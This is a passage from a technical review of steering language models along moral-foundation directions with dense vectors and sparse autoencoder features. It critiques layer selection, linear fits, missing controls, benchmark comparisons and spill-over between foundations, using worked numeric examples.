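The size of a shift is not always proportional to the steering strength. Under loyalty steering, the share of virtuous completions falls from 69% to 61% between +1 and +2 because more completions become neutral. This contradicts Hu and colleagues' description of the effect as monotonic. For sanctity, the four steps from −2 to +2 add 8, 40, 16 and 9 percentage points. Few people would call that response proportional, but a straight line fitted to the five sanctity figures has an R² of 0.94, which would pass Yu and colleagues' filter.

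The classification also doesn't show which foundation the vector promotes. GPT-5 judged whether a completion was virtuous, so a vector for general niceness could score well whichever of the five foundations it was named after. With the sanctity vector at −2, for example, the model wrote of a historic temple, "I was disgusted by its stench". Without steering, it wrote about being amazed by the temple's architecture. The steered completion could reflect a loss of reverence or a push towards unpleasant feelings of any kind.

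Over a wider range of strengths, the effect of steering on free text is not linear. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to speaking as a caring peer, and collected 1.4 million answers. A judge model counted an answer as successful if it expressed the concept and still responded coherently to the prompt. As the strength grew, fewer answers lacked the concept but more became incoherent, so the success rate first rose and then fell. The most successful strength differed greatly between concepts, and overall success rates ranged from 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the method.

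These concepts weren't moral foundations, and Fan and colleagues added their vectors at every generated token, which disturbs the text more than a single change at the end of a questionnaire prompt. Their result still implies that a dose–response slope measured between −0.20 and +0.20 describes only that range, because extending the line would overestimate the effect once the text starts to break down.

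### The layer was chosen on the result

Yu and colleagues used the MFQ-2 twice, first to find the layer where steering raised a foundation's score most and then to report how much it raised the score there. Because they chose the best of 32 layers, the reported slope is larger than a typical layer's. The scores are deterministic, so repeating the same items in the same words would reproduce the effect. The effect might not reappear with different items, since the layer could be best only for the wording of the originals.

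The selection also affects the sign. The filter accepts only positive slopes, so the count of 68 means that in 68 cases at least one layer had a positive and nearly straight response. It doesn't tell us how many layers responded the other way. Suppose that a meaningless direction has an even chance of a positive slope at each layer and that every response is straight. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so suppose too that the 32 layers amount to only five independent chances. The probability that at least one slope is positive is then:

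1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32

Across 70 cases, we would expect about 68 passes. The match with the actual result is a coincidence, because the number of independent chances is a guess. But the calculation shows why we can't tell a moral direction from a meaningless one by the number of passes alone.

The vectors come from scenes of violations, so adding the authority vector could plausibly raise or lower the model's endorsement of authority. If the slopes were positive at some layers and negative at others, the filter would hide this by keeping a positive slope.

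Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the layer before they looked at the steered text. They steered at layer 17 because their probe classified sentences most accurately there.

### Why nearly any direction gives a straight line

The second part of the evidence is the good fit of the lines. For small strengths, however, calculus leads us to expect a good fit for almost any direction. Let S(h) be the questionnaire score as a function of the activation h. If S is smooth, then:

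S(h + αv) = S(h) + α(g · v) + ½α²(vᵀHv) + …

Here g is the gradient, a list of how fast the score rises as each number in h increases, and H describes how those rates change as h changes. When α is small, the α² term is much smaller than the α term, so the change in score is close to α(g · v), a straight line in α with slope g · v. The derivation does not require v to have a moral meaning.

In the three-number example, the loyalty direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the third number was unrelated to the difference between betrayals and bad manners. Suppose the gradient of the loyalty score is (0.3, 0, 0.1). Steering along the loyalty direction gives a slope of 0.18, and steering along (0, 0, 1) gives a slope of 0.10. At small strengths, the score changes just as linearly along the second direction as along the first.

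A relative strength of 0.20 isn't tiny, so the later layers could have bent the response noticeably. The good fits do show that they mostly didn't bend it far. But an R² of 0.90 tolerates a good deal of bending, as this invented response shows:

| ρ | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

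The score rises three times as far on the positive side as it falls on the negative side, yet an ordinary regression line with an intercept has an R² of 0.90. The fits for care, fairness and sanctity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have R² values above 0.97.

The size of a slope is more informative than the straightness of the line. Since v has length 1, the slope g · v equals the length of the gradient g multiplied by the cosine similarity between g and v. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about ±1/64 with g. A dense vector with a similarity of 0.3 would therefore have a slope about 19 times as large as that of a typical random direction. The care slope of 0.239 may well be far above the random level and the authority slope of 0.041 close to it, but we can't tell without measuring that level in the same model.

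Even a large slope wouldn't show that the vector is the model's own direction for the concept. With the gradient (0.3, 0, 0.1), the direction (0.6, −0.8, 0) has a slope of 0.18, the same as the loyalty direction, although the cosine similarity between the two directions is −0.28. The slopes are equal because the directions share the component that affects the score and differ only in the rest.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, building a separate vector for each behaviour from each of seven prompt types. The vectors for one behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but performed similarly overall. A researcher who had tried only one prompt type might have concluded that its vector was the direction in which the model represents the behaviour.

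### Three missing controls

The most useful control would put random directions through the entire procedure, including the choice of layer. If random directions also passed in about 68 of 70 cases, passing would not distinguish the moral vectors from random ones, though the moral vectors could still have larger slopes. Random directions may be too weak a comparison, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. A stricter control would build vectors in the same way from examples with no moral contrast, such as long and short sentences, or from the original scenarios with their labels shuffled.

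Researchers could also choose the layer on some of the questionnaire's items and report the slope on the rest. The MFQ-2 has six items for most foundations, so they could use three for each step. This would remove the advantage of choosing and reporting on the same items, although all six would still share a format.

The last control is to remove the direction, because adding it can't show that the unsteered model relies on it. If the model's care ratings stayed the same after removal, it would mean that the model doesn't normally use the direction to produce them, even though adding it changes them.

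| Control | Yu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Not reported for steering | Not reported |
| Layer chosen without using the steering result | No | Yes, by probe accuracy |
| New inputs | Two further instruments, with a different vector | A fifth of the sentence pairs set aside, in the same format |
| Removal of the direction | Not reported | Not reported |

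Yu and colleagues computed a random baseline for the geometric similarity between sparse features and their dense vectors, but this baseline doesn't cover the model's answers.

Their further instruments come closest to a held-out test. They chose a layer using the MFQ-2, steered there along a direction from authority to care, and measured ratings of general human values and political ideology. The value scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76%), where chance would give half. However, the 84 cases come from only 14 models, and some of the six value scores are averages that include others. If we count each model once, a typical value score moved as predicted in 10 or 11 of the 14 models. Chance would produce at least 10 about 9% of the time and at least 11 about 3% of the time. Ideology moved as predicted in only four models. The test modestly supports the idea that the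 direction of a shift can be predicted for other values, but it doesn't cover the five vectors whose slopes make up the main result.

### Forecasts made before steering

Forecasting a shift is the most demanding kind of predictability, and studies outside morality suggest that it is partly achievable. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) used 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They split each dataset in half, using one half to build a difference-in-means vector and measure how cleanly the two sets of activations separated. They then steered six models on the other half and measured the slope of the response.

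Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of the positive set + total variance of the negative set)

Here μ is the difference between the two averages, and the total variance of a set is the sum of the variances of each number in its activations. In the example with two betrayals and two breaches of etiquette, μ was (3, 4, 0), whose squared length is 25. The variances of the three numbers are 2, 2 and 2 for the betrayals and 2, 2 and 8 for the breaches, which add up to 18. The ratio is 25/18, or about 1.4. If every activation were twice as far from the average of its set, μ would stay the same but the ratio would fall to about 0.35.

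Across datasets and layers, the correlation between the ratio and the slope ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. For all models together it was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in slopes. The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the average differences between either datasets or layers. Predictions from the ratio are therefore much better than guessing, but the prediction for any single vector can still be far off.

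To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the concept. The ratio tended to be higher the closer μ pointed to that direction (rank correlation 0.91), and it depended much less on how many other features were active. A low ratio may therefore mean that the examples haven't isolated the concept. However, Bhattarai and Alhanai gave each artificial concept a single true direction, so their experiment can't show whether a real moral foundation has one.

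Part of the correlation in real models could also come from how the steering vector is scaled. Contrastive activation addition normally multiplies the raw difference μ, so a longer μ both gives a stronger push at the same setting and raises the signal-to-noise ratio. Scaling can't explain all of the correlation, because the average cosine similarity between μ and the difference within each pair of examples doesn't depend on the length of μ and predicted the slopes almost as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. Braun likewise found that steering was more reliable when the differences within pairs agreed in direction and when the two sets separated well along the vector.

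For sparse features, the best predictor Khan and colleagues found was the geometry of the decoder directions. Measuring whether features tended to be active together added little.

Another option is to steer briefly and then predict the outcome. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of at most the first six steered tokens to predict whether the full answer would lack the concept, succeed or become incoherent. It scored around 0.7 on concepts it hadn't seen in training, measured by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the three outcomes, on which 1 is perfect. This avoids generating and judging whole answers, but the prediction can only be made after steering has begun.

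Yu and colleagues report no forecast of this kind for the moral foundations, and their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are mixed. Care separated best on Reddit and also had the largest steering slope. Fairness had the second-largest slope, although posts about fairness overlapped with the non-moral baseline and lay on the wrong side of it at some layers. The Reddit posts differ from the scenarios used to build the vectors, so this isn't the comparison that Bhattarai and Alhanai made. That comparison would require computing the signal-to-noise ratio from those scenarios for all 70 combinations of model and foundation, then comparing it with the slopes.

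A related forecast is how the model will answer without steering. Yu and colleagues say that their steering resembles persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 to monitor character traits as well as control them. Monitoring the care foundation in this way would involve measuring how far an activation lies along the care vector and using that to predict how strongly the model's answer will favour care. Yu and colleagues measured such positions for Reddit posts, but compared them with the labels people had given the posts, not with the model's subsequent answers.

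## Dense vectors and sparse features compared

Yu and colleagues compared dense vectors with composites of ten sparse features on moral foundations in four models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Five foundations per model gave 20 pairs of dose–response slopes. In 17 of the 20 pairs, the sparse composite moved the questionnaire score more than the dense vector did. A line fitted to the sparse slopes plotted against the dense ones had a slope of 2.57.

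A few very steerable pairs can produce a steep fitted line, so that figure doesn't mean the composites were typically 2.57 times as strong. Suppose four dense vectors have slopes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0, and the matching composites have slopes of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 5.0. The composite is ahead by only 0.1 in the first three pairs and is 2.5 times as strong in the last, yet the fitted line has a slope of 2.74. The count of 17 is less sensitive to such pairs. If the pairs were independent coin tosses, 17 or more would favour a given side about once in 780 trials. But the pairs come from only four models, two of which are versions of the same network, so the evidence is weaker than those odds suggest.

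The clearest gains were in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on authority and loyalty, the two foundations on which the model's dense vectors had the least effect.

### What the dense vector may have averaged out

Yu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning partly merged the model's signals for authority and loyalty with its representation of social norms, rather than erasing them. On this account, the dense vector averages out components that the sparse features recover.

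For example, suppose that violations of authority have the average activation (4, 5, 1) and breaches of convention have (1, 5, 1), where the second number represents respect for rules. Both involve rules, so the second number cancels when we subtract, and the dense vector is (1, 0, 0) after scaling to unit length. If the authority score depends mainly on the second number, with a gradient of (0.1, 0.5, 0), its slope is only 0.1 along the dense vector, compared with 0.5 along (0, 1, 0).

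Yu and colleagues, however, chose the sparse features by their similarity to the dense vector. A feature with the direction (0, 1, 0) has a similarity of zero to (1, 0, 0), so it would not be chosen. A feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose slope is 0.46, would be chosen because its similarity is 0.6. The composite can therefore regain a cancelled component, but only if a chosen feature combines it with something the dense vector already contains. Such features can also add other components, including ones that have nothing to do with authority.

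We can also work out how much of a composite's effect comes from outside the dense vector. Let c be the composite, v the dense vector, s their cosine similarity and u the direction of the part of c that is perpendicular to v, all with length 1. Then:

c = s·v + √(1 − s²)·u

If the score responds in a straight line at a given layer, the slopes add up in the same proportions:

slope(c) = s·slope(v) + √(1 − s²)·slope(u)

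The authority vector has a slope of 0.041 per unit of α. If the composite had a similarity of 0.5 to it and a slope of 0.12 at the same layer, the dense vector would account for about 0.02 of the 0.12, and the perpendicular part for the other 0.10. The weaker the dense vector's effect, the more of the composite's effect must come from other directions. The dense vector barely moved the authority and loyalty scores, so the gains on those scores are poor evidence that the ten features are the parts of the dense vector.

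Yu and colleagues say the comparison confirms that the features from their semantic validation causally affect behaviour, but they built the composites from the ten most similar features, regardless of their labels.

They could test their explanation without an autoencoder. If the comparison with social norms cancels part of the authority signal, an authority vector built against the other four foundations should keep more of that signal and have a larger slope.

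### Different layers and unequal disturbance

Each method had its own best layer, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues choose the layer by the slope per unit of α but compare models by the slope per unit of relative strength ρ, which is larger where activations are longer. The comparison covers four models, so it presumably uses the second unit. In the following invented example, the dense vector is stronger at both layers and in both units:

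| Layer | Average activation length | Dense slope per α | Sparse slope per α | Dense slope per ρ | Sparse slope per ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Later | 20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The selection rule picks the early layer for the dense vector (0.30) and the later one for the composite (0.15). This gives reported slopes of 1.5 and 3.0 per unit of ρ, so the composite seems twice as strong.

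Something like this may have happened in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for which Yu and colleagues list layer 3 for the dense vectors and layer 16 for the composites. In the two Llama models the layers are 14 and 16, so the distortion there should be small. Layer 16 isn't among the layers whose autoencoders they say they used (3, 7, 11, 15 and so on), so it may be layer 15 counted from one instead of zero. The dense vectors also had an advantage because Yu and colleagues could try them at every layer but had autoencoders for only every fourth.

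Comparing directions at equal strength is also a problem. Two directions of length 1 push the activation equally far at the same α, but the later layers may respond much more to one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the composite also reduced accuracy on general knowledge more than the dense vector did at the same relative strength. A direction that disturbs the model's outputs more in general will tend to disturb its moral ratings more too.

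To allow for this, researchers could measure how much each direction changes the model's next-token probabilities on neutral text. A common measure is the KL divergence, which for small pushes grows roughly with the square of the push's size. Suppose the composite raises the authority score by 0.60 with a divergence of 0.03, and the dense vector raises it by 0.40 with a divergence of 0.01. Pushing the dense vector √3 (about 1.73) times as hard would bring its divergence to about 0.03 as well. If the score rose in proportion to the push, the dense vector would then raise it by 0.69, more than the composite does.

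The two sets of experiments may have differed in something other than the direction. Yu and colleagues tested general knowledge with the same 2,000 questions throughout, so an unsteered model should get the same score in both sets. But unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 62.90% in the dense experiments and 65.20% in the sparse ones, and its base version scored 60.25% and 63.45%. A different prompt could explain this. If the questionnaire prompts also differed, part of the gap between the slopes could come from their wording.

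None of this shows that the dense vectors are stronger. The composites did well even though Yu and colleagues didn't choose the features by their effect on the questionnaire, and 17 out of 20 is a consistent result.

### A general benchmark with the opposite ranking

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a dozen methods on a different task, making a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. They used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of a sparse autoencoder, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it.

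The other methods learned each concept from 144 examples. Half were answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept, and half were the Gemma model's ordinary answers. The dense vector was the difference between the average activations for the two halves. Wu and colleagues had each steered model answer ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths. They used five instructions to choose the strength and the other five to score the model at that strength.

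A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept in broken text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses the same scoring and gives examples. A model steered with an alcohol feature correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. It got 2 points each for the concept and the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. A model steered with a China feature scored zero when it recommended sights in Beijing to someone who had asked about Montgomery, Alabama.

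The table gives average steering scores for some of the methods. It also shows how well each could detect the concept in a text, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
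| Dense vector | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse feature, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The dense vector scored higher than the sparse feature, but both scored far lower than asking the model to mention the concept. The dense vector's lead was mostly in the earlier layers. In the smaller model, the dense vector scored 0.297 and the sparse feature 0.177 at layer 10, compared with 0.178 and 0.151 at layer 20. At layer 31 of the larger model, their scores were almost equal.

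How well a method detected concepts was a poor predictor of how well it steered. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method but steered worse than most. When Wu and colleagues chose sparse features using the labelled examples instead of the published labels, detection improved greatly but steering didn't improve at all. Arad and colleagues similarly found that the texts that activate a feature are little help in predicting its effect when added.

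The result doesn't directly contradict the moral comparison, because the two studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues steered with one sparse feature per concept, whereas Yu and colleagues added ten together. Wu and colleagues also chose a suitable strength for each method and concept, and their score penalises damage to the text. A direction that strongly shifts ratings but degrades the model's answers would do well in a comparison of questionnaire slopes and badly on AxBench.

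Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, so bad labels may explain part of the sparse features' poor score.

### Better labels, and what they cost

Jørgensen and Hansen followed up this possibility. They replaced the machine-written labels with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, had given to their own posts. Their procedure has four steps:

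1. They run the posts through Gemma-2-9B and its autoencoder and calculate the share of each post's tokens on which a feature is active.
2. They treat a high share as a prediction that the post has a certain tag, such as "baseball", and measure how well these predictions match the users' tags. The measure, a calibrated F1 score, balances false alarms against missed posts and adjusts for how common the tag is.
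3. They drop tags with few posts, and features whose estimated influence on the output is low.
4. They keep the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag.

They steered by clamping each feature at every token to a fixed value chosen for that feature, and scored the answers on AxBench. With tags from several of the forums, the features performed about as well as LoRA did in Wu and colleagues' results, but not as well as prompting.

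The improvement doesn't seem to come from the way Jørgensen and Hansen applied the features. They ran the same test on 100 randomly chosen features with their original labels, which did about as poorly as in the original benchmark. They say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features, but that paper describes choosing the strength for each concept, so individual strengths can't explain the difference either. That leaves the selection of features and their labels, and both probably matter, because the selected features steered better than random ones even under their original labels. Leaving out the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference.

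But the comparison with LoRA favors the sparse features. Jørgensen and Hansen trained LoRA only on the original concepts, not on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored noticeably higher on the tags than on the original labels, probably because a tag such as "dinosaur" is simpler to understand, and LoRA might have improved as well. They didn't test a dense vector on the tags either, so their result doesn't show whether dense vectors or sparse features work better.

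Wu and colleagues started from a concept and tested how well each method produced it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead started from the autoencoder and kept the concepts that its features matched best. This is a reasonable way to find out whether good features exist, but someone who wants to steer loyalty can't substitute another concept that has a better feature.

The benchmark's judge adds some noise to all of these results. A cavalry feature made the model write about a hungry horse, and a Spain feature made it write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave both answers zero points for the concept. How well steering works may also depend on the autoencoder, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with features from Llama Scope, a collection made for the base version of that model.

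Sparse features lose one of their advantages if researchers need labelled data to find a feature that works. An autoencoder learns its features without labels, which should make it possible to steer towards a concept without first collecting examples. But researchers who have labelled texts can build a dense vector from them by subtracting the model's average activations on one group of texts from its average activations on the other. For moral foundations, the sparse method needs more than the dense one, because Yu and colleagues used the same set of about 200 scenarios per foundation for both methods, and the sparse method also needed an autoencoder.

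The data can be put to more use with sparse features, though. Jørgensen and Hansen use one set of tagged posts to label many features in a single run, and others can then check and reuse each feature's description. Labels also don't rule out breaking a direction into parts.

### Using an autoencoder to build a better vector

Some methods use both dense vectors and sparse features. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) uses a sparse autoencoder to measure what a steering vector does, instead of adding the autoencoder's features directly.

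One method measures a steering vector's effects by generating short texts with and without the vector, running both sets through the unsteered model and comparing the average feature values. This is useful because the text a feature is active on does not always show what adding its direction will do. For example, one feature is active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January", but adding its direction makes the model write the digits of a year, apparently because the direction promotes what normally comes next.

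Chalnev and colleagues measured these effects for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula that predicts them:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, ŷ is the predicted change in every feature, and M is a table with one column per feature. The list b contains the changes that occur whichever vector they add. To raise feature j, they use the direction:

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

and scale it to length 1. The first term is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature j. The second moves away from the changes that any steering tends to cause. Suppose M_j is (3, 4, 0) and Mb is (0, 0, 2). The two terms are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so s is (0.6, 0.8, −1) before scaling.

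Each of the 50,000 vectors was scaled to increase the model's prediction error by the same amount. Vectors that disturbed many features at once were therefore applied at lower strength, and their measured effects were smaller. As a result, the formula favours directions that raise feature j with little effect on other features.

They tested the method on base versions of Gemma 2, which continued the words "I think" while steered towards one of nine subjects, such as anger, Christianity or weddings. A judge model rated how well the text matched the subject and how coherent it was. They scaled each rating from 0 to 1 and multiplied the two. The table shows the average of each method's best scores.

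| Model | Dense vector | Sparse feature | Targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.338 |

The targeted vector was best on seven of the nine subjects in the smaller model. London inflates its lead, because the other two methods almost never got the model to mention the city. Without London, the averages are 0.238, 0.144 and 0.338, in the same order. In the larger model, the dense vector was best on four subjects, including Christianity and love.

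Part of the gain might come from the second term alone. When Chalnev and colleagues steered with only that term, the coherence rating rose from 0.64 without steering to 0.72. They noticed that nearly all of these texts contained a proper noun, so the names may have raised the judge's ratings. A fairer comparison would subtract the same term from both the dense vector and the sparse feature before testing them.

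Chalnev and colleagues' method needs a feature for the target. The autoencoder for the larger model had none for London, so they targeted a mixture of features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom, and still did much better than either of the other two methods. Loyalty would need a similar mixture, and someone would have to choose its features. They also fitted a rotation that turns a feature's decoder direction into a steering vector, for use with features whose effects they haven't measured. In the smaller model this scored 0.312 on average, below the targeted vector but well above the other two methods. On Christianity it scored only 0.087.

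An autoencoder can also clean the examples that go into a dense vector. The researcher encodes each activation, drops the features that don't distinguish the two sets or that clearly represent something else, decodes the rest and then subtracts the averages as usual. If a sentence-length feature were more active on the loyalty scenarios than on the conventional ones, the researcher could remove it from both sets. However, any part of loyalty that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct would also be lost.

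### The case for each

Dense vectors take little compute and can be built for almost any model. A vector for one moral foundation requires a few hundred sentences and a single pass through the model for each sentence. Yu and colleagues could build vectors at every layer of all 14 models, but they found autoencoders for only four of the models. A dense vector also doesn't depend on a separate network having learned the concept, as a sparse feature does.

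The advantage of sparse features over a dense vector is that people can examine and change the parts of a composite. For example, the authority features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include one for job titles containing "assistant". If it had been part of a composite, a researcher could have removed it and steered with the others.

Yu and colleagues didn't use this advantage in the comparison, because they added all ten features with equal weight. Their result is therefore evidence about one way of choosing a fixed direction, and doesn't measure how much a researcher could gain by choosing among the features.

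### A fair test on moral directions

A better comparison would keep everything the same except the direction:

1. Use the same scenarios, prompts and layers for both methods. Choose the layer on half of the questionnaire items and report the shifts on the other half.
2. Set the strength of each direction so that it causes the same disturbance on neutral text, as Chalnev and colleagues did with prediction error.
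3. Include a sum of ten random sparse features, and a composite of the ten features closest to a dense vector built from scenarios with shuffled labels.
4. Steer separately with the part of the composite that is perpendicular to the dense vector.
5. Ask the unsteered model in plain words to give more weight to the foundation, since prompting won on AxBench.
6. Score all five foundations on normal and reversed scales, along with written advice, and count each model once when summing up.

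The third step tests whether similarity to a moral vector matters. If the composite from shuffled labels moved the authority score as much as the real one, the gain would come from the autoencoder's directions in general. The fourth step would help test whether the dense vector averages something out. If it does, the perpendicular part should raise authority scores on both scales and make the model's advice more deferential. If the perpendicular part raises scores on all five foundations equally, the composite has probably gained its larger slope by making the model more agreeable.

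Researchers could also test the main argument for sparse features by asking people who haven't seen the steering results to remove the features whose labels look irrelevant to the foundation. They could then compare the reduced composite with the full one and with composites that lost the same number of features at random. If the labels are useful for steering, the reduced composite should keep most of its effect on the target foundation and move the others less.

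## Whether steering one foundation moves the others

Steering is selective when it moves the target foundation without moving the other four. One way to measure spill-over is to divide the shift in another foundation by the shift in the target. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a measure of this kind, the entanglement ratio, to cultural values. A ratio of 0 means there is no unintended shift, and a ratio of 1 or more means the unintended shift is at least as large as the intended one.

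The loyalty vector that Andersen and Dichas added to Gemma's activations was not selective at all by this measure. Loyalty rose by 5.7 points, and the other four scores each changed by more than that, so all four ratios exceed 1.

Zero may be the wrong standard, though. Among the Norwegian respondents, loyalty correlates with authority at 0.67 and with sanctity at 0.64. If a model's moral answers had the same structure as people's, a push that raised loyalty should raise those two scores as well. The Norwegian data give a rough idea of how much. When two people differ on loyalty, their expected difference on another foundation is:

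expected difference = r × (SD of the other foundation / SD of loyalty) × difference in loyalty

Here r is the correlation and SD is the standard deviation. For authority, a loyalty difference of 5.7 points gives 0.67 × (4.5 / 4.6) × 5.7, or about 3.7 points.

| Foundation | Expected from the Norwegian data | Gemma with the loyalty vector |
|---|---|---|
| Care | +1.9 | −7.7 |
| Fairness | +1.4 | −7.8 |
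| Authority | +3.7 | +8.4 |
| Sanctity | +4.0 | +5.9 |

Gemma's authority score rose more than twice as much as this estimate predicted, and its care and fairness scores fell instead of rising. Both started at 34.7 out of 36, so they had little room to rise, but that doesn't explain why they fell. The estimate is only a rough guide, because it compares different people and doesn't measure how one person's view of authority would change if that person became more loyal.

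### Overlapping directions and overlapping scores

Steering along one direction also moves the activation along every direction that is not orthogonal to it. If v and w have length 1 and cosine similarity c, adding αv to the activation moves it by αc along w. Suppose the loyalty direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the authority direction is w = (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.48, so moving the activation by 2 along the loyalty direction also moves it by 0.96 along the authority direction.

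One remedy is to subtract the overlap. The direction v − cw is perpendicular to w, so a push along it leaves the activation's position along w unchanged. But after v − cw is rescaled to length 1, a push of the same size moves the activation only √(1 − c²) times as far along v. That factor is 0.88 for a similarity of 0.48 and 0.44 for a similarity of 0.9. Reblitz-Richardson found an average similarity of 0.26 between foundations, which would reduce the movement along v by only about 3%. Loyalty and authority are harder to separate because they nearly coincide in all 14 models that Yu and colleagues examined, so the subtraction might leave little beyond noise.

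Even a perfect subtraction only fixes the position of the activation. The model's answers depend on the gradient of each score. Suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0, 0.1) for the loyalty score and (0.3, 0.1, 0) for the authority score:

| Direction of the push | Loyalty score per unit of α | Authority score per unit of α |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| v with its overlap with w removed | 0.04 | 0.17 |

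In this invented case, steering along v raises authority more than loyalty, as happened in Gemma. Removing the overlap increases the spill-over ratio from about 1.4 to about 4. Low similarity between two vectors therefore does not remove the need to score all five foundations after steering.

### Vectors and personas in the Norwegian study

Andersen and Dichas also built a vector for each of the two clusters, individualizing and binding. Each came from a single sentence and its negation. The binding sentence, for instance, affirms loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and care for traditions, and its partner denies all three. They added five times each vector at layer 15, with these results for Gemma:

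| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Individualizing vector, +5 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Binding vector, +5 | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 |

The individualizing vector lowered the care and fairness scores and raised the three binding scores by 6.5 to 8.4 points, the opposite of its intended effect. The binding vector lowered all five scores and halved the care score.

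The results for the two larger Qwen models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, were worse. With the loyalty vector, each model's five scores were within 0.13 points of one another, and with the vector's sign reversed they were within 0.04. The cluster vectors pushed Qwen3-14B's scores down to about 8.8 (individualizing) and 7.0 (binding), where 6 is the minimum. The model gave almost every item the lowest rating, whichever cluster the vector was meant to promote.

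Before using vectors, Andersen and Dichas tried to shift the same two clusters with persona prompts. The individualizing prompt told the model that it was someone who wants to protect the vulnerable and puts the individual before rules and group interests. The binding prompt described someone who values loyalty to family and community, respect for institutions and the preservation of traditions. Andersen and Dichas measured how much higher each cluster scored under its own persona than under the other one, then added the two differences. The sum was 32.6 points for Gemma, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B, which is an average of 10 to 16 points per cluster on a scale that runs from 6 to 36.

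The same calculation gives a total of about 2 points for Gemma's cluster vectors, compared with 32.6 for the personas. The individualizing scores averaged 30.8 under the individualizing vector and 20.0 under the binding one, a difference of 10.8 in the intended direction. But the binding scores averaged 22.3 under the binding vector and 30.9 under the individualizing one, a difference of 8.7 in the wrong direction.

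So Gemma can separate the two clusters in its answers, but these vectors didn't make it do so. Separating them was easier with the personas, since they practically spelled out which items to endorse. The personas also described whole clusters, not loyalty alone, so we don't know whether a prompt could have raised loyalty without changing authority.

Another persona described an adult Norwegian who takes part in a web survey and has a moderate moral outlook typical of the population. It reduced the squared Mahalanobis distance between the models' profiles and the Norwegian average by 44% in Gemma, 62% in Qwen3-14B and 77% in Qwen3-8B. Andersen and Dichas point out that the persona contains no information about the survey results, but the word "moderate" is itself an instruction to avoid extreme answers, and Gemma differed from the Norwegians mainly in its near-maximal ratings for care and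 fairness. They also wrote a version without the sentence about a moderate outlook, and comparing the two would show how much of the improvement comes from being Norwegian and how much from being moderate.

The failure of the vectors is weak evidence about activation steering in general, because Andersen and Dichas used only one pair of sentences per vector, one layer and one strength. They chose that strength, a factor of five, on NorMistral-7B, which failed the attention check, and it may have perturbed the Qwen models much more than Gemma. The uniform answers look more like the result of excessive steering than of a shift in moral outlook.

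### Vectors built against a neutral baseline

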